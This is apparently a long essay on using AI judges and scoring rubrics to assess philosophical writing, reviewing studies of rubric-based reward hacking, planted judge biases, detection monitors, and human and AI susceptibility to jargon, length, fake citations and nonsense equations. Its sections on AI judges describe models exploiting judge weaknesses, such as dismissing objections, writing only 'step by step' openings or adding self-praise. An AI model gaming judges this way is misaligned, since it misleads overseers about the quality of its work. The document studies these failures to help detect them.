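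Eli Alshanetsky accepts that an expert's choice of words is valuable evidence but doubts that journals can require it. He argues that without a public way to verify authorship, editors would have to rely on authors' promises and their own sense of what sounds human. Authors would need either a trusted name or a style that the right people recognize, and review would become less anonymous. A human-sounding style would itself become a proxy.

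In August 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude. The philosopher Simon Goldstein explains in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that he supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors. Within a month, the journal decided to prohibit AI-authored content. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes the journal as saying that journals identify talented researchers as well as spread knowledge, and that there are few other ways to identify such researchers.

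This reason would hold even if AI papers were excellent, because a good paper by Claude is little evidence of the ability of the person who submitted it. It matters less to a reader who only wants good arguments. In *Strokovna revija*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, a co-editor of the *Journal of Controversial Ideas* asks why a journal should reject a paper if the best human and AI reviewers agree that it meets the standard.

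## AI judges and scoring rubrics

Philosophy journals already struggle to find enough referees, and training a language model requires far more verdicts than running a journal. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 12,519 medical questions, with 16 answers to each question on each of five passes, or about a million answers in total. Cooper and colleagues found that an expert needs 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short philosophical critique. At ten minutes each, a million verdicts would take one person more than 80 years of full-time work, so developers who want to train on open-ended questions use another AI model as the judge.

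### From rubric to reward

A developer could simply tell the judge to rate each essay from 1 to 10, but the judge would then decide for itself what quality is. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, which people can read and correct. In the version that Mahmoud and colleagues use, each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid. The judge only decides whether each criterion holds. The reward is

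*R* = (Σ *w* × *g* over positive criteria + Σ |*w*| × (1 − *g*) over negative criteria) / Σ |*w*| over all criteria

where *w* is a criterion's weight and *g* is 1 if the judge decides that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The reward is always between 0 and 1.

The table shows an invented example of a short rubric applied to two essays. Both essays are about whether a traveller survives when a teleporter scans their body, destroys it and builds an exact copy on Mars.

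| Criterion | Weight | Careful essay | Hasty essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a clear position on whether the traveller survives | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Distinguishes being the same person from being exactly alike | 2 | No | Yes |
| Addresses the objection that the machine could make two copies | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Attributes to Derek Parfit a view he rejected | −1 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.8** | **0.9** |

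The careful essay spends four pages on the problem of the two copies, which have equally good claims to be the traveller but can't both be, since there are two of them. The hasty essay mentions this problem in one sentence, calls it a technicality and gets Parfit wrong, yet it earns the higher reward. The judge arguably made no mistake, because dismissing an objection is one way of addressing it.

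### How well AI judges rate arguments

Before using an AI judge, a developer would want to know whether it can tell good philosophical arguments from bad ones. Cooper and colleagues built their dataset to measure this. It contains 951 critiques of 442 positions in ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind, AI safety and politics. Models wrote about half of the critiques. Experts scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

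- *centrality*: how much it would hurt the position if the claims under attack were false
- *strength*: how far the critique refutes those claims
- *correctness*: how much of the critique is true
- *clarity*: how well a careful reader can pin down what it means
- *dead weight*: how much of it contributes nothing
- *single issue*: whether it sticks to one point
- *overall*: how good it is, all things considered

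Centrality multiplied by strength gives the extent to which the critique refutes the position.

The scoring guide guards against several easy ways to inflate a critique's score. A critique that only says the position doesn't justify its claims, or that most philosophers disagree with it, should generally get a strength of zero. A complaint that the position ignores the complexities of the issue is dead weight unless it names them. But adding bad arguments to a good one usually doesn't lower centrality times strength, so a critic rewarded for that product alone could send forty arguments and hope that one works. The other scores discourage this. A complete refutation accompanied by errors and padding might get only 0.5 overall.

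To test an AI judge, Cooper and colleagues compared its ranking of critiques of the same position with the main expert's ranking. When the judge reversed the expert's order of two critiques, the error was the difference between the expert's scores. Reversing critiques scored 0.45 and 0.43 counted as an error of 0.02, while reversing critiques scored 1.0 and 0.1 counted as 0.9. The best model, GPT-5, had an average error of 0.080, slightly less than half the 0.173 for random ratings.

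Extended reasoning made little difference overall. It reduced Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, but both differences are within the margin of uncertainty. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

Cooper and colleagues also used a second measure, which averages a judge's errors over the dimensions. On 209 critiques that two of the experts had rated, the second expert differed from the first by 0.139 on average, while GPT-5 differed by 0.208. Four to six experts also rated about 50 critiques and then discussed them for seven or eight hours, after which only three large disagreements remained. This supports the researchers' view that people can agree on arguments without agreeing on conclusions. However, the raters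 were a small group of collaborators, and the researchers accept that other raters might have produced different results.

### A mistake about "is" and "ought"

Many philosophers think that purely descriptive premises can't establish a moral conclusion. One position in the dataset claims to do it anyway:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
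3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, the argument fails because premise 1 already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Premise 1 is only a claim about what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks there are no moral obligations could accept it.

Another critique begins with the same sentence but objects to premise 2. If everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then whenever she believes that people ought to do something, they ought to do it. That is a moral claim, so the argument's premises aren't purely descriptive. The same experts scored this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

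Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9. Its explanation included the reason the critique fails, which is that premise 1 describes a belief, followed by the claim that the premise "smuggles in normative content". This was one of the model's largest errors, but Cooper and colleagues consider it fairly typical because the model reached a wrong conclusion with little reasoning. Showing models a few examples made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these errors.

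A writer trained against this judge could learn to repeat the standard objection to a kind of argument without checking whether it applies. For example, the objection that an argument relies on an unstated "ought" is often correct, so the judge would rate most uses of it correctly while still rewarding those where it doesn't apply.

Cooper and colleagues also warn that a judge could score well on the dataset without understanding the arguments, partly by recognizing the researchers' writing style. The model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. Such a judge would be useless for training, because a model can learn to imitate a style much more easily than it can learn to find flaws in arguments.

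### Scores in 2026

Those results are for models from 2025 and earlier. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports newer ones, from August. The dataset, now called LMCA, has grown to 560 positions and 1,461 critiques. It makes up 60% of the index, which also tests whether a model's answers are logically consistent and whether it can reason about decision theory. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6, and the researchers estimate that a perfect reasoner would score about 91.

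On LMCA alone, the best models also remain well below the estimated ceiling. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Expert disagreement limits it to about 85. The score can't be compared with the earlier 0.080, which measured ranking errors. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to approach the ceiling in about a year.

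A judge's score also depends on its instructions. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) used part of LMCA to test how training had changed the way some models rate. The original rating instructions aren't public, so the study used its own, and the paper cautions that only comparisons between models given the same instructions are meaningful.

Smaller models are less reliable even on everyday debate topics. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) had 12 openly available models compare pairs of arguments and checked their choices against crowdworkers'. The highest agreement was 0.493, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only one crowdworker had judged each pair, so some of the disagreement may be human error. When the researchers repeated the test, the models' verdicts changed in fewer than 8% of cases. Smaller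 models were more stable but less accurate.

All these tests use existing arguments. Cooper and colleagues added some critiques because the best AI judges had rated them highly or disagreed about them. This is a mild form of selection against the judges, and training applies far more selection pressure.

### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the effect of that pressure in medicine and science. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, with rubrics written for each question. The judge was the cheap and relatively weak GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. They checked the results with a reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that was not used in training.

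Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge credited but hadn't at the previous check. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Domain | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% throughout |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% throughout |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the apparent progress was undeserved credit. The weak judge's scores kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate test of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the model peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in undeserved credit in medicine, so training a larger model didn't solve the problem.

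The two judges looked more similar before training. Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with human experts on a 100-point measure that weights passes and fails equally. The strong judge scored about 80 in both domains, and the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. A developer who saw only these figures might well choose the cheaper judge. The panel members scored only 79 to 81, so the panel can also be wrong. Requiring all three members to reject a criterion makes the estimates of undeserved credit conservative.

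### How undeserved credit arises

The researchers used AI models to sort 53,447 cases of undeserved credit and found three types of failure, all easy to imagine in philosophy.

In 36% of cases, the criterion had several requirements and the judge gave credit when only some were met. For example, a rubric for the teleporter essay might say "states the two-copies objection and explains why it fails". An essay that describes the two copies vividly but doesn't explain why the objection fails meets only half of this criterion, but the judge may give it full credit.

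In 35% of cases, the judge gave credit for something that wasn't in the essay. Suppose the rubric requires the essay to explain why memory matters to survival. The author writes only that the traveller on Mars remembers everything, so the traveller has survived. A judge who knows the literature can supply the missing step, that people survive as long as their memories continue, and then credit the author with it.

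In the remaining 29%, the judge matched the criterion too loosely. For example, a rubric might require the distinction between being the same person and being exactly alike, and the judge might give credit for a different distinction about personal identity, such as the one between mind and body. Claude Opus 4 made a similar mistake about Aunt Dahlia when it accepted an objection that was on the right topic but directed at the wrong premise.

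The weak judge gave undeserved credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the three types of undeserved credit occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore suspect that these errors come from the task of checking text against a rubric, not from one model's weaknesses. Human experts also have difficulty with this kind of grading. Cooper and colleagues report that raters sometimes disagreed about how much credit to give a vague critique that pointed towards a good one. Models occasionally seemed to make a correct point by accident, then wrote something that showed they hadn't understood it.

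### When the rubric is at fault

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers. In medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare a model's answers from before and after it was trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the later answers on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the earlier ones on 78.4% without it.

The judges without the rubric also scored the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

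| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Criteria of this kind carried about 90% of the weight, while criteria for being correct or leaving something out carried less than 9%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 52% to 50%. It is much easier to list what a good answer contains than to list all the ways an answer can mislead.

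This evidence is correlational, since the researchers didn't train a model on rubrics with different weights. They also told the judges without the rubric to count false claims and penalize padding, so the reversal partly reflects those instructions. But a medical answer with more false claims is worse whatever the judge's instructions. The result was closer in science, where the model trained with the strong judge won 37.6% of comparisons against its untrained version.

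### A warning sign from the model itself

Few developers can afford to have three frontier models check every criterion throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper diagnostic, the *self-internalization gap*, which needs no outside judge. At regular points in training, the developer shows the model a question and its rubric and has it write ten answers. The developer then calculates how likely the model is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) without the rubric, minus the average with it.

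If the average log-probability per token is −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 1.35 times as likely when the model is given the rubric. As the gap approaches zero, the model's ordinary answers more closely resemble those it writes with the rubric.

In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97. It was closest to zero within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked. The weak judge's own scores were highest at or near the end of training, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen no reason to stop earlier.

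The method works because the answers written with the rubric were good. In medicine, even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel when given the criteria, far more than the trained models scored without them. It could already supply most of the medical content and only needed to be told what to include. Philosophy may be different, because telling a model to answer the two-copies objection doesn't enable it to answer well. If it can't, a shrinking gap shows only that the essays it writes without the rubric are getting closer to the ones it writes with the rubric.

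The gap also can't reveal a bad rubric. In medicine, with the strong judge, the gap kept moving towards zero until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### Planting a bias on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's biases in advance, so it is hard to tell when a model begins to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a known bias. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature. The features were certain words, blessing phrases, praise for the answer itself and a fixed format.

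Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on instruction-following tasks and medical questions, testing one feature per run. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus while the rubric score stalled or fell. The researchers suspect that in the other two, the feature was too rare for the model to discover in time.

| Training questions | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began |
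|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio is the odds that a good answer had the feature divided by the odds that a poor one did, measured over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. At first, self-praise was more common in poor answers, and the model took more than 450 steps to exploit it. The model usually exploited features that were about equally common in both much sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that rewards for good answers also reinforce whatever tends to come with them. If so, training makes the model more likely to produce the feature, which fits Lyu and colleagues' exposure rule. Six runs with one small model are weak evidence,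 though the pattern held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

Exploiting a planted bias also made the model worse at its task. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8. It scored 47.4 after training without a planted bias and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

Wang and colleagues then built an AI agent that searches the training records for the start of exploitation, without access to the separate scores. Its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately detected nothing in three of the runs. A shortcut can look like ordinary style in a single answer and become obvious only when someone compares early answers with late ones.

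### Rewarding objections and distinctions

None of these experiments trained a model to write philosophy, so applying their results to a philosophical rubric is an inference. Like most criteria in the medical rubrics, "addresses objections" and "draws distinctions" reward an essay for including something. A model trained on them would probably write essays that include more objections and distinctions but develop each one less. Suppose a rubric gives equal credit for addressing each of five objections, and a serious reply takes 600 words while a dismissal takes 40. Five dismissals would then earn full credit in 200 words, while one serious reply would earn a fifth of the credit in 600.

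Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a model might learn early in training to answer objections and draw distinctions. Careful philosophers do both, so these features probably accompany good essays before anyone optimizes for them. That makes them sensible rubric criteria, but it may also mean that training reinforces them quickly, whether or not the replies and distinctions are any good.

More precise wording would help somewhat. "States the two-copies objection and explains why it fails" is better than "addresses objections", but it could lead the judge to give full credit to an essay that does only one of the two. The developer could split it into two criteria, with most of the weight on the explanation. A rubric could also penalize an essay for drawing a distinction its argument doesn't use, but penalties only cover tricks the rubric's author has thought of.

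A developer could instead ask the judge to rate how far each reply refutes the objection, much as Cooper and colleagues' experts rated critiques. This rating is closer to what matters, but it requires the kind of judgment that Claude Opus 4 lacked in the case of Aunt Dahlia, and newer models are still worse at it than the experts.

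## Formalism, jargon and obscurity

When a rubric includes rigour, an author can look rigorous by adding symbols. Judges without a rubric also respond to style. Some readers admire a difficult text more because they can't follow it, so an optimizer may be able to win their approval without improving the argument. But needless difficulty can also lower ratings. The effect depends largely on what makes the text hard and who is judging it.

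### How difficulty comes to look like depth

Difficulty can be evidence of depth. Suppose 10% of papers are deep, and 60% of deep papers are hard to read, compared with 20% of shallow ones. A hard paper then has a 25% chance of being deep. If philosophers learn to write shallow papers obscurely, so that 60% of these are also hard to read, the chance falls to 10%, the same as for any other paper.

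In *The Guru Effect*, the French cognitive scientist Dan Sperber tries to explain why readers so often think a text is profound when they have failed to understand it. The French version, *L'Effet-Gourou* (2009), starts from the idea that people expect what they hear to be worth the effort of understanding. "The train leaves at 5:16" is better than "the train leaves 22 minutes after 4:54" because it gives the same information for less work. We usually stop trying to understand a stranger who is confusing, but when we trust the speaker, we expect to learn more from the extra effort.

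Readers also defer to authors on claims they can't check. In one of Sperber's examples, a pupil doesn't understand his teacher's proof that there is no largest prime number, but accepts the result because the teacher says it is a proof. That is sensible, since mathematics teachers are usually right about such proofs. A reader of philosophy who skips the formal appendix trusts the author in the same way, but often has less reason to.

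Finally, readers interpret obscure writing charitably. When a fortune-teller says she sees a tall man, a bird and loved ones suffering, her client is amazed, because the whole family fell ill after a holiday dinner of turkey bought from a very tall man. An obscure sentence similarly allows many interpretations, and a trusting reader tends to choose one that fits the author's reputation. If none works, the reader may conclude that the thought was too deep to express simply.

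The guru effect becomes harmful when it reinforces itself. A reader who trusts an author finds something profound in an obscure passage, and then trusts the author more because of it. If other people take that reader's admiration as a reason for their own, a community can come to overrate the author. Sperber illustrates obscure writing with sentences from Heidegger, Sartre, McLuhan and Derrida, though he allows that each writer may have had an important thought he couldn't put more simply. Sperber offers a psychological argument rather than an experiment, but parts of his account are easy to test.

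### Nonsense equations

Kimmo Eriksson's *The nonsense math effect* (2012) tested whether meaningless mathematics makes research look better. Eriksson, a mathematician who had moved into social science, recruited 200 American adults through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All reported having a postgraduate degree and experience reading research reports.

Each participant read the abstracts of two well-cited papers, one about food-sharing among foragers and one about how a criminal record affects job seekers, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one abstract, chosen at random, saying that the researchers had developed a mathematical model of "sequential effects". The sentence included an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract was about sequential effects.

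| Field of degree | Participants | Average rating advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology were not fooled. Eriksson says the same of those with medical degrees, but 16 people are too few to show that, since their ratings are compatible with anything from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 11. Experience with research reports gave no protection, as people who had read more than 100 were at least as impressed as those who had read 10 to 100.

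Eriksson suspects that mathematical training explains the difference, but he didn't test this directly. The added sentence also claimed that the researchers had done extra work, so some participants may have rewarded that claim rather than the symbols, though either way they gave credit for something they hadn't understood.

### Irrelevant brain scans

Deena Weisberg and colleagues ran a similar experiment with neuroscience in 2008. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes its design. Participants read about psychological findings and rated explanations of them from −3 to 3. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while bad ones only restated it. Some explanations of each kind also contained irrelevant neuroscience.

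One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The bad explanation, that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, only restated the finding. In the neuroscience version, brain scans showed that frontal lobe circuitry "known to be involved in self-knowledge" causes the mistake. This doesn't explain why people overestimate rather than underestimate what others know, although it sounds like a cause.

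Among 81 people without special training, adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the average rating of bad explanations from −0.73 to 0.16 and left the rating of good ones almost unchanged. It also raised the ratings of bad explanations among 22 students taking a neuroscience class, but not among 48 experts, who rated good explanations lower when they included it.

Later results are mixed but mostly support a small effect. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect among laypeople. In their own online study of 430 people, adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations again raised their ratings mainly among people with less expertise, but the increase wasn't significantly larger for bad explanations than for good ones.

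Their classroom experiment had the opposite result. Over more than a decade, 887 biology and biochemistry students each rated one explanation of the finding about known facts, on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding irrelevant neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed that of the bad one (−0.04 without it and 0.07 with it). The sample was large, but the experiment used only one finding, and in the online study ratings varied as much between findings as between good and bad explanations.

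Other sciences may have the same appeal. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor reported in *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* (2016) that people prefer explanations with irrelevant information from a more fundamental science, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology. A student project failed to replicate this, but it may not have been sensitive enough, because it also found no clear preference for good explanations over bad ones, a particularly strong effect in the original study.

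Some of the appeal may come from length. In a study of 322 people, *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* found that longer explanations were more satisfying, although other experiments suggest that length alone doesn't account for the effect of adding neuroscience. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports, in a review of earlier work, that people also prefer explanations that add an empty label. Philosophers coin many labels, and a writer who says that people keep promises because of their "diachronic normative commitment" may have said only that they keep promises because they promised.

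### Nonsense that sounds profound

In the experiments on equations and brain scans, participants could still understand most of what they read. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, used statements with no intended meaning, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", taken from websites that combine impressive words at random. In the first of four studies, 280 students rated ten such statements for profundity from 1 to 5. The average was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. Students who did better on tests of reflective thinking and verbal ability tended to give lower ratings.

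This shows that people can find meaning where no author put any, as the fortune-teller's client does. It doesn't show that obscurity raised the ratings, because a random sentence has no plain version to compare it with. In later studies, Pennycook and colleagues included real motivational quotations, which participants rated as more profound than the nonsense. A replication of related work on personality had mixed results, but it concerned which people are most receptive to such sentences, so it has little bearing on whether the sentences impress people in general.

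In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published an article in the cultural studies journal *Social Text* that argued, among other things, that physical reality is a social and linguistic construct. He then revealed that he had deliberately filled it with nonsense about physics and mathematics. The journal didn't use outside peer review at the time, and the editors hadn't sent the article to a physicist. The hoax is evidence that editors will defer to a scientist on science they can't check, especially if he seems to be on their side. It is weaker evidence that the field couldn't tell sense from nonsense, which critics of postmodern theory took it to prove. A single hoax can't show how often editors defer in this way or whether expert referees would have caught the nonsense.

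### When long words backfire

Obscure writing doesn't always impress people, but many students try it. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) reports a survey of 110 Stanford undergraduates in which 86% admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. Oppenheimer then ran five small experiments to test whether this works.

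In the first experiment, Oppenheimer took excerpts from personal statements for graduate study in English and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym. Seventy-one students each read one version and decided whether to admit the applicant. On a scale from −7 to 7, the originals averaged 0.67 and the versions with the longest words −2.1. Automatic replacement can produce clumsy sentences, so in another experiment he used it to replace long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones. Readers of the simplified version rated its author as more intelligent, at 4.80 out of 7 compared with 4.26 for the original.

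The experiment closest to philosophy used two published translations of a paragraph from Descartes' *Meditations*. Thirty-nine students read either the simpler or the more complex translation, and half of them knew Descartes was the author.

| Named author | Simpler translation | More complex translation |
|---|---|---|
| Descartes | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Anonymous | 4.7 | 4.0 |

The figures are average ratings of the author's intelligence out of 7. Descartes' name raised them a lot, but the complex translation got lower ratings than the simpler one with or without his name. This counts against a simple version of the guru effect, in which difficult writing becomes an advantage as soon as the reader trusts the author.

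Oppenheimer calls the effect "extremely robust", which is too strong. With two-sided tests, the statistics he reports give p-values between about 0.05 and 0.10 for the main comparisons in his first four experiments. If style had no effect, differences at least that large would turn up by chance in about 5 to 10% of experiments. All four differences are in the same direction, so together they are better evidence than any one of them.

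### What separates the two sets of findings

One difference is whether readers can tell that the difficulty is needless. Stanford students could understand Oppenheimer's long words and see that shorter ones would have worked. Most of Eriksson's participants from the humanities presumably couldn't tell whether the equation belonged in the abstract. Oppenheimer notes that his result may depend on readers who were able and willing to work through the text.

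Oppenheimer's experiments made the whole text harder to read, whereas Eriksson's and Weisberg's added impressive technical material to prose that stayed clear. Their readers could enjoy an easy explanation and also give credit for the added material.

Readers' judgments of an author also depend on what they blame for the difficulty. In Oppenheimer's last experiment, 27 students read an essay either in normal print or in faint, streaky print from a printer low on toner. Those who read the faint copy rated the author as more intelligent, at 5.0 compared with 4.0. Oppenheimer suggests that they blamed the printer and overcorrected for it. Sperber's trusting readers similarly don't blame the author, because they think the subject is hard. Oppenheimer expected his results to reverse if people came to associate difficult texts with intelligent authors, and a student who has spent years reading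 Hegel may already do so.

Philosophers may also react to philosophical jargon differently than undergraduates do. Specialists find it easy to read, and an author who doesn't use it can seem like an outsider. A referee might therefore reward a paper for saying "supervenes on" where "depends on" would be just as accurate.

If these explanations are right, a system optimized for human approval would learn to write a clear introduction, a clear conclusion and a technical middle that few of its judges could check. This is harder to catch than writing that is obscure throughout, because the clear parts make readers think they have understood the whole.

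### Style and AI judges

An AI judge can reward style, and the best-documented bias is towards length. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues had a GPT-4 model answer general instructions in its usual way, more concisely and at greater length. A GPT-4 judge then compared the concise and long answers with the usual ones. The concise answers won about 23% of comparisons and the long ones 64%. Some of the longer answers may have been more helpful, but asking a model to write more doesn't give it any new knowledge.

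In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Anirudh Bharadwaj and colleagues tested how reward models, which score answers for training, respond to five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, and the models preferred the answer with more of it in over 60% of cases. In existing preference data, the features on average correlated negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with those of a strong reward model (+0.36), so the model favored these features more than its human raters did.

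Citations can also sway a judge that doesn't look them up. Guiming Chen and colleagues (2024) added fake references to answers and found that both human and AI judges were susceptible to them. Philosophical essays offer many chances to sway a judge this way, since a footnote to a relevant book can make almost any claim look established.

There is less evidence about technical notation. In *BadScientist* (2025), Fengqing Jiang and colleagues had an AI system write computer science papers about experiments that never took place. One of its strategies was to include rigorous-looking proofs with hidden gaps. AI reviewers gave many of the fabricated papers scores high enough for acceptance, sometimes after raising concerns about their integrity. The papers also used other tricks, such as implausibly large improvements, so the study doesn't show how much notation by itself impresses a reviewer.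 Repeating Eriksson's experiment with AI judges and philosophy abstracts would be cheap. A model that is good at mathematics might not rate an abstract higher for including the equation, just as his mathematically trained participants didn't.

The appearance of careful thought can influence an AI judge. Qian Wang and colleagues (2025) found that phrases imitating reflection, such as "wait, let me think about it", affected reasoning models' verdicts. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Yulai Zhao and colleagues gave AI judges a question, its correct answer and a reply that contained only an opening such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". The judges often accepted the reply as correct.

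Training a model against judges with these weaknesses can increase the features the judges overrate. Prasann Singhal and colleagues (2023) showed that much of the improvement from training on human feedback came from longer answers, and that rewarding length alone reproduced most of that improvement. The answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment also became much less concise, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton's critic learned to rely on emphasis. Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo (2024) found that people noticed fewer factual errors in assertive answers, and reported preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

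But training doesn't always produce longer or more elaborate text. Zhao and colleagues discovered the issue when a model they were training stopped solving problems and wrote only short openings, which the judge rewarded. A developer who watches only for padding could miss this failure. None of these experiments measured whether training increases unnecessary formalism.

### What a formal proof proves

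Formalism can also be the best part of a philosophical argument. A *formal proof* derives a conclusion from stated premises by fixed rules, so a computer can check every step. The check shows whether the conclusion follows, not whether the premises are true.

Kurt Gödel, one of the greatest logicians of the 20th century, left an argument for the existence of God in a manuscript dated 1970. It concerns "positive" properties, which are roughly perfections. In a version by the logician Dana Scott, the main steps are:

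1. For every property, either the property or its negation is positive, but not both.
2. Anything that a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
3. So something could have any given positive property. An impossible property would imply every property, including its own negation, and then both would be positive.
4. Being God-like, which means having all positive properties, is itself positive. So there could be a God-like being.
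5. Existing necessarily is positive, so a God-like being would exist necessarily.
6. If there could be a God-like being that exists necessarily, then there is one.

In 2013, the computer scientists Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo used software to confirm that the conclusion of Scott's version of Gödel's ontological argument follows from its premises. Some news outlets reported that computer scientists had proved God exists. But the proof assumes that necessary existence and being God-like are positive properties, and the software could check it without any account of what "positive" means. An atheist can therefore accept that the proof is valid and still reject a premise.

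The formal work was still valuable, because it revealed problems that are hard to see in prose. More than forty years after Gödel wrote his manuscript, a theorem prover found that his own premises contradict each other. He counted a property as an *essence* of a thing if it necessarily implies everything true of that thing, but didn't require the thing to have the property. An impossible property, such as being different from oneself, implies everything, so it is an essence of every object. He also held that a thing exists necessarily only if something must have each of its essences. Nothing can be different from itself, so nothing could exist necessarily. But his premises also imply that necessary existence is positive, and that something could therefore have it. Scott's version avoids the contradiction by requiring a thing to have its essence.

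The software also confirmed an objection that the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had raised in 1987, which applies to Scott's version too. If it is raining in Paris, a God-like being has the property of existing while it rains in Paris. Its essence implies all its properties, and something necessarily has that essence, so it is necessarily raining in Paris. The same reasoning makes every truth necessary, which almost nobody believes. Later versions of the argument change the premises to avoid this result. The formalism showed what someone who accepts the premises would also have to accept, though it didn't settle whether God exists.

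### Telling use from ornament

Suppose an essay gives the formula *W* = *E* × *R*, where *W* is moral wisdom, *E* is a person's experience and *R* is how much they reflect on it. A reader can start by restating the argument in plain words, which here gives something like "wisdom requires both experience and reflection". That is sensible but not new. Gödel's argument holds up well when restated this way, because the plain version still has premises and steps that a reader can dispute.

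The reader can then remove the formalism and see what is lost. If the essay never uses its equation to calculate or derive anything, deleting the equation doesn't change the argument. But without formal definitions, few people would notice that Gödel had left out a condition, or that the omission made his premises inconsistent.

Readers can also test a formula by asking what it rules out. Taken literally, the wisdom equation implies that someone who doubles their experience without reflecting any more becomes twice as wise. If the author would accept *E* + *R*, or the smaller of the two, just as readily, the multiplication sign means nothing. Shogenji's coherence formula passes this test because it is precise enough to have definite flaws, such as rewarding repetition.

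A paper can fail these tests and still be good. Some ideas are hard to put simply, and a definition may seem useless until a later paper uses it. Passing the first test is also weak evidence if the person restating the argument is too generous. A language model can turn almost any passage into a reasonable plain sentence, sometimes by adding meaning that the passage lacks. A better check is to have several people or models restate the passage separately. If one says that it denies free will, another that it redefines free will and a third that it is about moral blame, the depth they found probably came from their own interpretations.

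## Novelty ratings and manufactured novelty

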